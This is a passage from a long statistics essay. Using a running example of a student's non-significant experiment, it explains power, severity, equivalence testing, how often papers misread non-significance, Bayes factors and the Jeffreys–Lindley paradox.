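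It is a better test than Hopewell's, though, because someone has considered how large an effect must be to matter, and because a reader with a stricter standard can apply it to the same interval. If approval required an improvement of 3%, the reader could tell from the interval, without repeating the trial, that the drug would fail. Knowing only that the drug had passed at 1% would not be enough. Hopewell's interval would be just as useful to his dissertation committee. It contains both 0 and 10, so they could see that the experiment had not decided between the two theories, which they could not have learned from a report that he had accepted f = 0.

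## When a non-significant result supports the null hypothesis

Hopewell's 95% interval, from −1.3 to 18.3 points, includes zero, so he has not shown that the manipulation works. His result doesn't justify the claim that it has no effect either, though a supporter of the prevailing theory might want him to report that. Some non-significant results do justify roughly that claim, and nobody could tell from the p-value of 0.089 alone that his is not one of them.

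### "Accept" and "fail to reject"

Most students now learn that they can reject a null hypothesis or fail to reject it, but never accept it. Grogan-Kaylor (2025), in *The Value of Accepting the Null Hypothesis*, gives this as the rule for standard, non-Bayesian models. The main reason for this rule worried Hopewell when he wrote up his dissertation. If he had tested f = 10, he could have accepted that hypothesis too. The rule also agrees with Fisher's view that no test can establish a null hypothesis.

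JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, illustrates the rule against accepting the null hypothesis with an insecticide that seems to do nothing for some plants. Accepting the null hypothesis would mean calling the insecticide ineffective, when the grower may have used the wrong amount or the plants may have an infection that it cannot treat. This advice is sensible, but it concerns a different mistake, which is generalising too far. If the dose was wrong, the insecticide had no effect in the trial, and the null hypothesis about the trial was true. The grower would be wrong to conclude that the insecticide never works, and a larger trial with the same dose would not help.

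Neyman and Pearson could write "accept" because in their theory a test leads to an action. That use of the word is harmless as long as someone has calculated how often the test leads to false acceptance and finds that rate tolerable.

Researchers often use the procedure without doing that. *Edwards, Lindman, and Savage (1963) on why the p-value is still so dominant*, a post on Alexander Etz's blog, attributes this to a mixture of the two theories. It says researchers run a Neyman–Pearson test but tolerate a huge beta, because they follow Fisher in seeing a non-significant result as only a failure to find strong evidence. The post goes too far in treating acceptance as the only alternative to rejection, since Neyman and Pearson allowed for doubt. But it includes a good example from the 1963 article. When an experiment is too expensive, people often don't run it, which amounts to choosing an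 alpha of 0 and a beta of 1, because without the experiment they can't reject the null hypothesis, whether it is true or false.

"Fail to reject" is a safe conclusion, but it gives readers very little information, and scientists sometimes need more. Grogan-Kaylor's examples include whether a cheap treatment works as well as an expensive one, and whether warm parenting is equally beneficial in different countries. Bayes factors can provide direct evidence for a null hypothesis, but they require a prior, unlike power, severity and equivalence tests.

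### Two experiments with the same p-value

Suppose another student repeats Hopewell's experiment with a hundred times as many subjects. Her standard error is 0.5, and she finds a difference of 0.85 points. This is 1.70 standard errors from zero, the same as Hopewell's result, so her p-value is also 0.089.

Her 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 1.83 points, and the rival theory's prediction of 10 is 18 standard errors from her result. She has excellent grounds for saying the manipulation makes a difference of no more than about two points. Hopewell can't rule out a difference of 18 points. A precise study of a tiny effect and a weak study of a large one can give the same p-value, so a reader needs the standard error, or something equivalent, to tell them apart.

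Even the larger study does not show that f is exactly zero. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, quote Tukey's remark that the effects of A and B are always different "for some decimal place". This may be too strong, since some treatments presumably do nothing, but no finite experiment could distinguish an effect of zero from a sufficiently small one. A researcher can only hope to support the claim that f lies in some range around zero, and somebody has to decide how wide that range may be.

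### Power after the result

In 1955 Neyman criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had introduced the term "degree of confirmation" for the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. Neyman applied a one-sided test to one of Carnap's examples, could not reject the null hypothesis, and asked whether the data therefore confirmed it. He answered that failing to detect a departure from the null hypothesis did not confirm it in any sense, because with so few observations the chance of detecting one was "extremely slim" even if it existed (quoted in Mayo, 2026, *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results*). The situation would have been "radically different", he wrote, if the power had been above, say, 0.95.

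If a test would almost certainly reject f = 0 when f is 10, its failure to reject is a good reason to doubt that f is 10. Hopewell's test had a power of only 0.52, so its failure to reject is not a good reason for that doubt. To raise the power to 0.95, he would need a standard error of about 2.8, which would require more than three times as many subjects.

Neyman made the same complaint about Fisher's field trials. Frank Yates, Fisher's colleague, wrote that without evidence of an interaction between two fertilisers, the average responses to them "may be taken" as the appropriate measures of their effects. Neyman asked whether this was inductive reasoning or a decision to act.

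Suppose, for example, that nitrogen adds 20 bushels an acre on land without phosphate and nothing on land with it, and that the yields of plots treated alike have a known standard deviation of 10 bushels. With three plots for each combination of treatments, a 5% test will miss this interaction 59% of the time. The experimenter will then typically report that nitrogen adds about 10 bushels. Farmers who use phosphate will buy nitrogen that doesn't raise their yields, and the others will underestimate its effect by half. With six plots for each combination, the test would still miss the interaction 31% of the time. Fisher was considering that many by 1937, and Neyman was pleased to learn this.

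It is surprising that Neyman discusses confirmation at all. In the comments under *Neyman*, another post on Mayo's blog, a reader pointed out that Neyman was only advising people who wanted to form an "intuitive feeling of confidence", and that his most famous papers justify tests purely by their long-run performance. Mayo replied, much as she had argued about Pearson, that hypothetical repetitions help us understand the data in front of us. The reader seems right about Neyman, but low power is a reason for caution on either view.

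### Power at the observed effect

To calculate power, a researcher has to choose an alternative, and some choose the effect they have just observed. Hopewell would then calculate the power of his test against f = 8.5 and get 0.40.

This figure, often called observed power, adds no information to the p-value. In a test like Hopewell's, a result exactly at the cut-off always has an observed power of 0.50, and a non-significant result always has less, so by this standard every experiment with a non-significant result was weak. The student with a hundred times as many subjects would also get 0.40, although her test was practically certain to detect an effect of 10 points. Observed power also falls as the observed difference shrinks, even though a smaller difference gives better grounds for saying that the effect is small. If Hopewell had found a difference of only 1 point, his observed power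 would have been 0.05.

Hopewell's best estimate of f is 8.5, so 0.40 is his best estimate of the power he really had, but it is a very rough estimate. Across the values of f in his 95% interval, the power of his test ranges from 0.05 to 0.96. More importantly, he wants to know how often his test would miss an effect large enough to matter, and he can't learn how large that is from the effect he happened to find. He has to choose the alternative on other grounds, such as the rival theory's prediction or the smallest gain that would interest a school.

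### Severity

Power against a fixed alternative also has a shortcoming, which is that it doesn't depend on how the experiment came out. Hopewell's test has a power of 0.52 against f = 10 whether he finds a difference of 9.7 points, which just misses the cut-off, or no difference. Finding no difference is much better evidence against a large effect. Mayo reports that Cox and his co-author Hinkley called power irrelevant once the data are in, but that Cox agreed a version based on the actual result was relevant to interpreting a non-significant result.

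Mayo and Spanos use such a version, which they call severity. By their definition, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test had a very high probability of producing a result that agreed with it less well if the claim were false. To find the severity for the claim that f is below 10, Hopewell calculates the probability that the difference would exceed 8.5 points if f were 10, which is 0.62. The probability would be higher if f were above 10, so 0.62 is the lowest it could be if the claim were false.

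| Claim | Power if f equals the limit | Severity, difference of 8.5 | Severity, difference of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f is below 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| f is below 10 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| f is below 15 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| f is below 20 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99997 |

Hopewell's result gives a severity of 0.95 only to claims as weak as "f is below 16.7". If he had found no difference, he could have ruled out an effect of 10 points quite well, even though his test had low power.

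Severity is specific to each claim, so he can also calculate it for the claim that f is above zero. If f were zero, a difference smaller than 8.5 would occur 95.5% of the time, so this claim passes with a severity of 0.955. His data therefore support "f is above 0" better than "f is below 10". Readers would not learn this from a report that he had accepted f = 0.

### Is severity a measure of evidence?

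One objection to severity is that it is an old calculation under a new name. Mayo herself says that the severity for "f is below 10" is just the p-value for f = 10. A reader could get the same information from confidence intervals, since 16.7 is the upper end of Hopewell's 90% interval. Someone who doubts that p-values measure evidence has the same reason to doubt severity. Mayo's defence is that researchers should use these numbers differently, by calculating them for several effect sizes and not only for zero. They then won't mistake a non-significant result from a weak test for evidence of no effect. That is a real benefit, but it does not settle whether the numbers measure evidence.

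Severity can also look like the probability of a hypothesis. Stephen Senn, a statistician who works on drug trials, commented on Mayo's blog that it seems to have some similarity to Fisher's fiducial inference. For the claim that f is below 10, both give Hopewell 0.62. Mayo and Spanos deny that severity is the probability of a hypothesis. They say it measures how well a test has probed a claim, and that it is a property of the whole test procedure, including the inference, and not of the claim.

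Suppose that f could only be 0 or 10. The claim "f is below 10" would then mean that f is 0 and pass with a severity of 0.62, while "f is above 0" would mean that f is 10 and pass with a severity of 0.955. These claims contradict each other, but both have a severity above one half. A reader who took 0.62 as modest support for f = 0 would be wrong, since the likelihood ratio is 4.1 in favour of f = 10. Mayo and Spanos can answer that severities do not have to add up to one, that 0.62 is not high, and that their framework requires the null and alternative hypotheses to cover every possible value of f between them.

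A larger experiment makes the difficulty harder to dismiss. Suppose Hopewell had a power of 0.95 against f = 10 and found a difference of 5.4 points, just short of the cut-off. This would meet Neyman's standard, and the claim that f is below 10 would pass with a severity of 0.95. But the result would still be 1.7 times as probable if f were 10 as if it were 0. These findings are consistent if f can take any value, because an effect of about 5 points fits the data much better than either theory does. Hopewell could therefore say that f is probably below 10, in whatever sense of "probably" he could defend, but not that the data favour the prevailing theory over its rival. High power and high severity can help to rule out large effects, but they do not show that zero explains the data better than a particular alternative.

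### Equivalence tests

Rainey (2026), in *Equivalence Tests Using {marginaleffects}*, recalls a speaker who said, roughly, that they expected no effect and that, just as they expected, the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher who argues this way is most likely to get the desired result from a small, careless study. An equivalence test removes this advantage by making "the effect is large" the hypothesis that the researcher has to reject.

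In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (*PNAS*, 2026), Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner urge researchers in the life and natural sciences to use a version called two one-sided tests, or TOST, which is already well established in drug regulation. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would still be negligible. If the margin is 10 points either way, the researcher tests the hypothesis that f is 10 or more and the hypothesis that f is −10 or less. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that f lies between −10 and 10. Running two tests does not increase the risk of error here, because at most one of the hypotheses can be true, and the test of that one has no more than a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

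Hopewell's difference is 3.7 standard errors above −10, so he can easily reject a large harmful effect (p = 0.0001). But it is only 0.3 standard errors below 10, which gives a p-value of 0.38. He needs to reject both hypotheses, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two, and the result is inconclusive. The 0.38 is one minus the severity of 0.62, because both calculations use the same area under the same curve.

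He could have reached the same conclusion by checking whether his 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. It does not, because it runs from 0.3 to 16.7. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. The student with the larger study has a 90% interval from 0.03 to 1.67, which is within the margin, so her result is equivalent to zero by this standard.

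Tomek and colleagues give similar examples with heart rates and an equivalence margin of 3 beats per minute. Two small groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but they did not pass the equivalence test either. With many more measurements, another non-significant difference passed the test. In a third example, the difference was significant and also equivalent to zero, because the sample was large enough to detect a difference too small to matter.

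The *TST Tutorial* warns that a result can also be significant and fail the equivalence test without showing that the effect is large. If Hopewell had found a difference of 10.5 points, he would have rejected f = 0 and failed to show equivalence. He still could not have concluded that f is above 10, because the p-value for the hypothesis that f is 10 or less would have been 0.46.

Hopewell's experiment had little chance of showing equivalence. The observed difference had to fall between −1.8 and 1.8 points, which would happen only 28% of the time even if the manipulation had no effect. He would need about twice as many subjects to raise this chance to 80%.

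### Choosing the margin

A margin of 10 points is generous. A result inside it would count against the rival theory's prediction, but it would not show that the manipulation is useless, since a school might be glad of a gain of 5 points. Tomek and colleagues give an example of a more cautious margin. If a drug halves a muscle's force, and an increase in acidity of about 0.3 pH units could explain this, they suggest a margin of 0.1 units. If the observed change in acidity is then equivalent to zero, acidity alone does not fully explain the loss of force. If Hopewell likewise used a third of the predicted effect, his margin would be 3.3 points, and no result could show equivalence, because with a standard error of 5 the margin must be more than 8.2 points.

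The result of an equivalence test can depend heavily on the margin. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of several studies, used a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. In one of the studies, the estimated effect was −0.102 and the equivalence test just failed, with a p-value of 0.051. It would have passed with a margin of 0.25. Researchers who choose the margin afterwards can often get the answer they want, which is a good reason to fix it in advance. Drug regulators use a standard margin, treating two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

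Tomek and colleagues see no flaw in researchers choosing different margins if they state and justify them. In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively. They propose reporting a margin calculated from the data that will contain the true effect with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The obvious choice for Hopewell is 16.7 points, the smallest margin at which his result would pass. Each reader can then apply his own standard, as with a confidence interval, but a regulator who has to approve or refuse a drug will still need a fixed margin.

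### How often papers make the mistake

A University of Oxford press release about the *PNAS* paper said that, "according to sources", researchers read non-significant results as showing "no effect" in about 50% of research papers and conference presentations. Times Higher Education's *'Flawed' use of non-significant data 'killing further research'* (2026) attributed the figure to the paper itself. But the paper gives no percentage. It calls the mistake widespread and cites two earlier works on how common it still is.

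One of these is a 2019 comment in *Nature* by Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane. It reported that about half of 791 articles had made the mistake, which is probably where the 50% comes from. The three invited readers to sign the comment in *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), where they said it focused on the absurdities of so-called "proofs of the null". The other is the study by Murphy and colleagues, which found a much higher rate and also lists earlier counts by Finch, Hoekstra, Aczel and their colleagues. All of these counts are of articles, so the basis for the claim about conference presentations is unclear.

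| Count | Material | Share reading non-significance as no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finch and colleagues | One psychology journal, selected years from 1940 to 1999 | 38% |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | 242 articles in one psychology journal, 2002–2004 | 63% |
| Aczel and colleagues | Abstracts of 132 articles in three psychology journals, 2015 | 72% |
| Amrhein, Greenland and McShane | 791 articles | About 50% |
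| Murphy and colleagues | 599 articles in ten psychology journals, 2009, 2015 and 2021 | 81% |

Much of the variation probably comes from what each team counted as a mistake. Murphy and colleagues looked only at articles that mentioned a non-significant result in their discussion sections. They counted "X did not predict Y" and softer wording, such as "the groups were similar", as mistakes, but not "we did not find an effect". If an article contained both correct and incorrect statements, they very often chose an incorrect one as the better guide to what its authors believed. Two coders working separately agreed only 79% of the time on whether a statement was a mistake, and the lead researchers settled the rest. A narrower but more informative figure is that about 58% of the articles made a claim about people in general, such as "men and women do not differ", and not only about the people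 in the study. Only about 5% discussed in any detail the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

Papers also make stronger claims about non-significant results in their shorter parts, the abstract and title. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, which covers 283 articles, found that 41% of results sections reported a non-significant result as no effect, compared with 64% of abstracts. Of the 44 titles that referred to such a result, 37 reported it as no effect.

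A reader of the Times Higher Education article called such complaints "puritan", arguing that trained scientists can look at the numbers and ignore the phrasing. Tomek replied that people often read quickly, and that other papers then repeat "there was no difference" without the numbers needed to check it. The risk of wrongly accepting the null hypothesis is greatest in fields where most studies have low statistical power. Fitzgerald argues in a discussion paper for the Institute for Replication that power is so low in economics that many published findings of no effect are probably false acceptances.

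Some researchers in these surveys may have meant only that any effect was too small to matter. Murphy and colleagues considered this defence, but none of the 599 articles they surveyed stated what size of effect would count as negligible.

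## Can a test say how unlikely a hypothesis is?

Someone who reads a non-significant result as "no effect" usually wants to know the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Rozeboom wanted statistical methods to move towards providing that probability. A p-value doesn't provide it, but we can calculate it from Hopewell's data if we give each hypothesis a prior probability and specify exactly what the alternative hypothesis predicts. Both choices can change the answer a great deal.

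### From prior odds to posterior odds

Write P(H0) for the prior probability of the null hypothesis, P(data | H0) for the probability of the data if it is true, and P(H0 | data) for its posterior probability. There are two ways to calculate the probability that the null hypothesis is true and these data occur, and they must agree:

P(data) × P(H0 | data) = P(H0) × P(data | H0)

The same equation holds for H1. Dividing the first by the second gets rid of P(data), and leaves

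P(H0 | data) / P(H1 | data) = [P(H0) / P(H1)] × [P(data | H0) / P(data | H1)]

This is Bayes' rule for odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that f can only be 0 or 10. Hopewell's difference of 8.5 points favours f = 10 by 4.06 to 1. A reader who began with even odds should now give f = 0 a probability of 1/(1 + 4.06), or 0.20. A supporter of the prevailing theory might have begun with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of f = 0. Her odds would now be 10/4.06, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.71. The two readers disagree about whether the prevailing theory is probably right, although the p-value is 0.089 for both of them. The posterior probability would also be 0.089 for someone who began by giving f = 0 a probability of 0.28, but the experiment provides no reason to begin there.

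More data would bring the two readers closer to agreement. If Hopewell ran the experiment twice more and found 8.5 points each time, the three likelihood ratios would multiply to 67. The first reader would then give f = 0 a probability of 0.015, and the second 0.13. Rozeboom warned that the formula applies only when the background assumptions are not in doubt, so if Hopewell had made the same scoring mistake in all three experiments, both readers would be too confident.

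### An alternative with many values

The rival theory predicts exactly 10 points, but most alternative hypotheses specify only that f is not 0. To calculate the probability of the data under such a hypothesis, a Bayesian gives each possible value of f a weight and takes the weighted average of the data's probability across those values. The resulting likelihood ratio is called a Bayes factor. The weights are a second prior, separate from the prior odds between the hypotheses.

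Suppose that if the manipulation has any effect, f follows a normal curve centred on zero, so that it is as likely to harm as to help and small effects are more likely than large ones. Let r be the standard deviation of this curve divided by the standard error. From a formula in Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, the Bayes factor in favour of f = 0 is

√(1 + r²) × exp(−(z²/2) × r²/(1 + r²))

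Hopewell's z is 1.70 and his standard error is 5, so the only thing left to choose is the standard deviation of the alternative.

| Standard deviation of f under the alternative | Bayes factor | Probability of f = 0, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.4 against f = 0 | 0.41 |
| 20 points | 1.06 in favour of f = 0 | 0.51 |
| 50 points | 2.4 in favour of f = 0 | 0.71 |
| 500 points | 24 in favour of f = 0 | 0.96 |

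The same 8.5-point difference is slight evidence against the null hypothesis in the first row and strong evidence for it in the last. This is because only values of f between 0 and 17 fit the result better than zero does. An alternative with a standard deviation of 10 puts 46% of its weight on those values, while one with a standard deviation of 50 puts only 13% on them. Most of the second alternative's remaining weight is on effects so large, or so harmful, that they would almost never produce a difference of 8.5 points. The evidence therefore favors a precise null hypothesis over a vague alternative unless the data are far from what the null predicts.

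Jeffreys gave Bayes factors verbal grades, in steps of half a power of ten. He described evidence against the null hypothesis as "not worth more than a bare mention" for a factor of up to about 3.2, substantial from there to 10, strong up to 32, very strong up to 100, and decisive beyond that. On this scale Hopewell has substantial evidence against f = 0 if the alternative is f = 10, but evidence worth only a bare mention if the alternative is the normal curve with a standard deviation of 10. The boundaries are conventions, like the 5% level, and a grade means little to a reader who doesn't know which alternative was used.

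### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The Bayes factor depends on r, so widening the alternative changes it in the same way as reducing the standard error. The student with a hundred times as many subjects found a difference of 0.85 points, with a standard error of 0.5 and the same p-value as Hopewell. If the alternative has a standard deviation of 10, her Bayes factor is 4.7 in favour of f = 0. Starting from even odds, the probability that f = 0 is then 0.83, compared with 0.41 for Hopewell.

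The same thing can happen with a significant result. With 10,000 times as many subjects as Hopewell, the standard error would be 0.05, and a difference of 0.129 points would have a p-value of 0.01. A test would reject f = 0 at the 5% level, but the Bayes factor would be about 7 in favour of f = 0, raising the probability that f = 0 from 0.5 to 0.88. A large enough sample will produce this conflict however small the p-value is. Jeffreys described the effect in 1939, and Dennis Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957.

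Lindley spread the alternative's prior probability evenly over an interval but left the interval's length out of his formula. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, recounts how Maurice Bartlett quickly corrected this and pointed out that the length makes the posterior probability of the null hypothesis much more arbitrary. Someone who tries to be neutral by making the interval ever longer will end up certain that f is 0, whatever the data. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, treat the paradox in this form, and Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, takes it as a warning to Bayesians against using infinitely wide priors in tests. The effect surprises many Bayesians because they are used to estimating f, where the prior's influence fades as the data accumulate, whereas the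 influence of the alternative's width persists when they test an exact value.

Both calculations are correct. The p-value is 0.01 because 0.129 is more than two and a half standard errors from zero. The Bayes factor compares zero with effects that are typically around 10 points, and compared with those, a true effect of zero predicts the result very well. If someone had proposed in advance that f is exactly 0.129, the data would have favoured that value over zero by about 28 to 1.

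So the paradox matters only if exactly zero is a serious candidate. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes it to the use of an exact null hypothesis in place of a small range of acceptable values, and sees it as a conflict between statistical and practical significance. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, say that this substitution is safe when the range extends less than a quarter of a standard error on either side. If Hopewell's null hypothesis really means "less than 1 point either way", then f = 0 is a good stand-in for it in his own study, where a quarter of a standard error is 1.25 points, but not in the study with a hundred times as many subjects, where it is 0.125 points.

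*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that an analyst can avoid the paradox by testing an interval, since one prior can then cover both hypotheses. For example, a single normal prior for f with a standard deviation of 10, and no extra weight on zero, gives an 8% chance that f is within 1 point of zero. Hopewell's result lowers this to 6%, and the larger study's result raises it to 62%. The two results still have the same p-value, but few people would find it paradoxical that a precise estimate of 0.85 makes a small effect more probable.

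*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that remove the dependence on sample size. A simpler way to get the same result would be to narrow the alternative whenever the standard error shrinks. But Hopewell's opinion about how much a manipulation might help learning shouldn't depend on how many subjects he can afford.

Particle physicists can't dismiss the paradox by saying that no null hypothesis is exactly true because, according to Cousins, they often take seriously a null hypothesis that holds to far greater precision than they can measure, while the alternative covers a range far wider than the measurement error. He gives examples in which this range is wide enough to reverse the conclusion drawn from a result four standard errors from the null. For a result at five standard errors, the usual threshold for announcing a discovery, the range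 would have to be roughly 270,000 times the standard error to do this. Cousins reports that statisticians have not agreed on how to resolve the paradox, or on whether it matters for scientific communication.

### How improbable can the null hypothesis be?

Because the choice of alternative matters so much, several statisticians have calculated how low the probability of the null hypothesis could go if the alternative were as favourable to rejection as possible. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) worked out such limits in *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research*, and Berger and Sellke extended them. The table gives the limits for an exact null hypothesis when the null and the alternative start at even odds. The column for Hopewell applies the same formulas to his result.

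| Alternatives allowed | Hopewell, p = 0.089 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| Symmetric about zero | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.068 | 0.009 |
| Symmetric, with no more weight on large effects than small ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| Normal, centred on zero | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.133 | 0.024 |
| The –e p ln p bound | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.111 | 0.018 |

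If any alternative is allowed, the most favourable one puts all its weight on the value that fits best, which for Hopewell is 8.5 points. The likelihood ratio is then e^(z²/2), or 4.24. Nobody could have chosen this alternative without seeing the data. A symmetric alternative has to put equal weight on −8.5, which adds little to the likelihood, so the ratio falls by about half. In the third row, the alternative also cannot favour any particular size of effect. For Hopewell, the most favourable alternative of this kind spreads its weight evenly between about −12 and 12 points. Among normal curves, the most favourable has a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

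Even in the most generous row, the null hypothesis is more probable than the p-value might suggest. Berger and Sellke calculated that an analyst using symmetric alternatives would have to give the hypothesis a prior probability of 0.15, and then choose the alternative that best fits the data, for a result with p = 0.05 to lower its probability to 0.05. They doubted that anyone would accept such an analysis, but a researcher who simply rejects the hypothesis at p = 0.05 doesn't have to defend these assumptions.

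Sellke and colleagues derived their bound from the p-value alone. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the probability curve has a height of 1 everywhere. If it is false, small p-values should be more common. They represented this with a family of curves of height k × p^(k−1), where k is between 0 and 1 and a smaller k concentrates the p-values more heavily near zero. For an observed p below 1/e, or about 0.37, the curve is highest when k = −1/ln p, and its height there is 1/(−e p ln p). The Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis can therefore be no lower than

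−e × p × ln p

At p = 0.05 this is 0.41, or about 2.5 to 1 against the null hypothesis, which Jeffreys would have considered worth no more than a bare mention. If the odds were even before the test, the probability of the null hypothesis is still at least 0.41/1.41, or 0.29.

With f = 10 as the only alternative, however, Hopewell's null hypothesis had a probability of 0.20, well below the bound of 0.37. This is partly because the two-sided p-value doesn't reflect the direction of the result, which was the direction expected if f = 10. But the bound from his one-sided p-value, 0.27, is still too high, because the bound applies only to alternatives that meet a certain condition. Among p-values below any given limit, the share that are also below half that limit must not fall as the limit gets smaller. If f is exactly 10, that share does fall. About 78% of the p-values below 0.05 are also below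 0.025, but only 70% of those below 0.001 are also below 0.0005. An alternative that includes some very large effects would produce more tiny p-values. Allowing only f = 10 concentrates the results around 10 points, which makes a moderate p-value like Hopewell's relatively more probable.

The bound for symmetric alternatives, 0.23 at p = 0.05, is lower than 0.29 for a similar reason. The best such alternative puts all its weight on two points. Sellke and colleagues consider this class of alternatives much too large, but it isn't too large for Hopewell, because his rival theory predicts a single value, and in one direction.

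They also describe a simulation that requires no opinions about hypotheses. It consists of a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% will be of ineffective drugs, and typically nearer 50%. An ineffective drug gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of trials, while an effective drug of any strength does so in at most about 3.7%. A very effective drug will usually give a much smaller p-value.

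If we know only that the p-value was below 0.05, however, ineffective drugs could make up as little as 4.8% of the trials. Hopewell's data show the same gap. Suppose the alternative has a standard deviation of 50, and a reader who began with even odds hears only that the difference was at least 8.5 points in either direction. The reader should give f = 0 a probability of 0.09, close to the p-value. On learning that the difference was exactly 8.5, the reader should raise this to 0.71, because a much larger difference would be expected under the alternative. Berger and Sellke attribute most of the conflict to the p-value's use of the whole set of results at least as extreme as the observed one, in place of the observed result itself.

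All these figures are lower limits, so a high one shows that the data are weak evidence against the null hypothesis. But a low one doesn't show that the null hypothesis is improbable, because the most favourable alternative may be one that nobody believes.

### When the question is about direction

So far the null hypothesis has been that f is exactly 0. Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, objected that most experimenters want to know whether a new treatment is better, not only whether there is a difference. (Roger Berger is not the James Berger who wrote with Sellke.) For Hopewell, the null hypothesis would then be that f is 0 or less, and his one-sided p-value would be 0.045.

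If the prior for f is a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, and zero gets no extra weight, the posterior probability that f is zero or less is 0.064. With a standard deviation of 50, it is 0.045. Widening the prior further brings this probability closer to the p-value, whereas in the test of f = 0, widening the prior made the null hypothesis almost certain. Casella and Berger proved that for data like these and any prior that is symmetric about zero and gives no more weight to large effects than small ones, the p-value is the lowest the posterior probability can be.

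The probability that the manipulation is harmful can be even lower under other priors. If f could only be −10 or 10, with equal prior probability, the probability of harm given Hopewell's result would be 0.001, and the p-value would greatly understate the evidence against harm.

Casella and Berger concluded that the conflict comes from the extra weight on zero. Anyone who gives the null hypothesis a probability of one half has to assign that half to values of zero or less. Of those values, zero fits Hopewell's positive result best, so putting the whole half there favours the null hypothesis as much as possible. Casella and Berger doubted that such a prior could be impartial. Stephen Vardeman, commenting on their paper, went further and said that good scientists treat their theories as convenient fictions and would never put a spike of probability on one exact value.

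Berger and Sellke thought that an analyst who gave the null hypothesis a prior probability much below one half would convince nobody. The reasonable prior seems to depend on the question. The prevailing theory implies that f is 0, so psychologists who take it seriously should give that exact value some prior probability. A school that wants to know whether the manipulation helps or harms its pupils has no such reason to single out 0.

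Berger and Sellke replied to Casella and Berger that the agreement in one-sided tests made the problem with p-values worse. A p-value of 0.05 can be close to the probability of one null hypothesis and far below that of another, so a reader can't learn a single way to interpret it. This is a good objection to reading p-values as probabilities of hypotheses, but a weaker one to reporting a p-value as a fact about the data and interpreting it according to the particular problem.

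### When a small p-value does mean an improbable hypothesis

C. N. Morris, another commentator on Casella and Berger, used an election to show when the two numbers agree. Mr Allen wants to know whether at least half the voters oppose him. Past elections were close, so before any poll his support is assumed to follow a normal curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Morris compared three possible polls with nearly the same p-value.

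| Voters polled | Share for Allen | One-sided p-value | Posterior probability that he is behind | Power if his support is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 0.021 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 57.5% | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 52.3% | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.998 |

The smallest poll should comfort him least, because its result would be surprising whether he was ahead or behind. Even if his true support were 60%, about as high as it could plausibly be, a poll of 20 would show 75% or more only about one time in eight. In the largest poll, the p-value closely approximates the probability that he is behind.

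Here a given p-value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis in a larger sample. In the test of f = 0 it was weaker, because the same p-value in a large sample means the estimate is very close to zero. A rule for adjusting p-values to sample size would therefore have to depend on the researcher's question.

Morris requires the test to have good power against the values of f that are typical under the alternative. He added that the alternative must also include the values between those and the null value. Suppose f could only be 0 or 10, and Hopewell found a difference of 5 points with a standard error of 2.5. His power would be 0.98 and his p-value 0.046, but the result would be equally probable under both hypotheses.

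For a question about direction, then, a small p-value does indicate that the null hypothesis is improbable if no single value was especially plausible beforehand, the prior favoured neither direction, and the range of plausible effects is wide compared with the standard error. For an exact null hypothesis, the p-value usually has to be much smaller. If the alternative is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, Hopewell would need a difference of 15.3 points, with a p-value of about 0.002, to lower the probability of f = 0 from 0.5 to 0.05. Starting from odds of 10 to 1 in favour of f = 0, he would need 19.4 points and a p-value of about 0.0001. Either calculation also requires that he didn't select the p-value from several analyses.

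A precise alternative makes this easier. If f can only be 0 or 10, he needs a difference of about 12.4 points, with a p-value of 0.013, to go from even odds to a probability of 0.05. In his comment on Casella and Berger, I. J. Good mentioned his rough rule that p = 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 4 against an exact null hypothesis when the alternative specifies a direction. He took such a p-value as a reason to collect more evidence, provided the experiment had been worth doing.

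### Whether a hypothesis can have a probability

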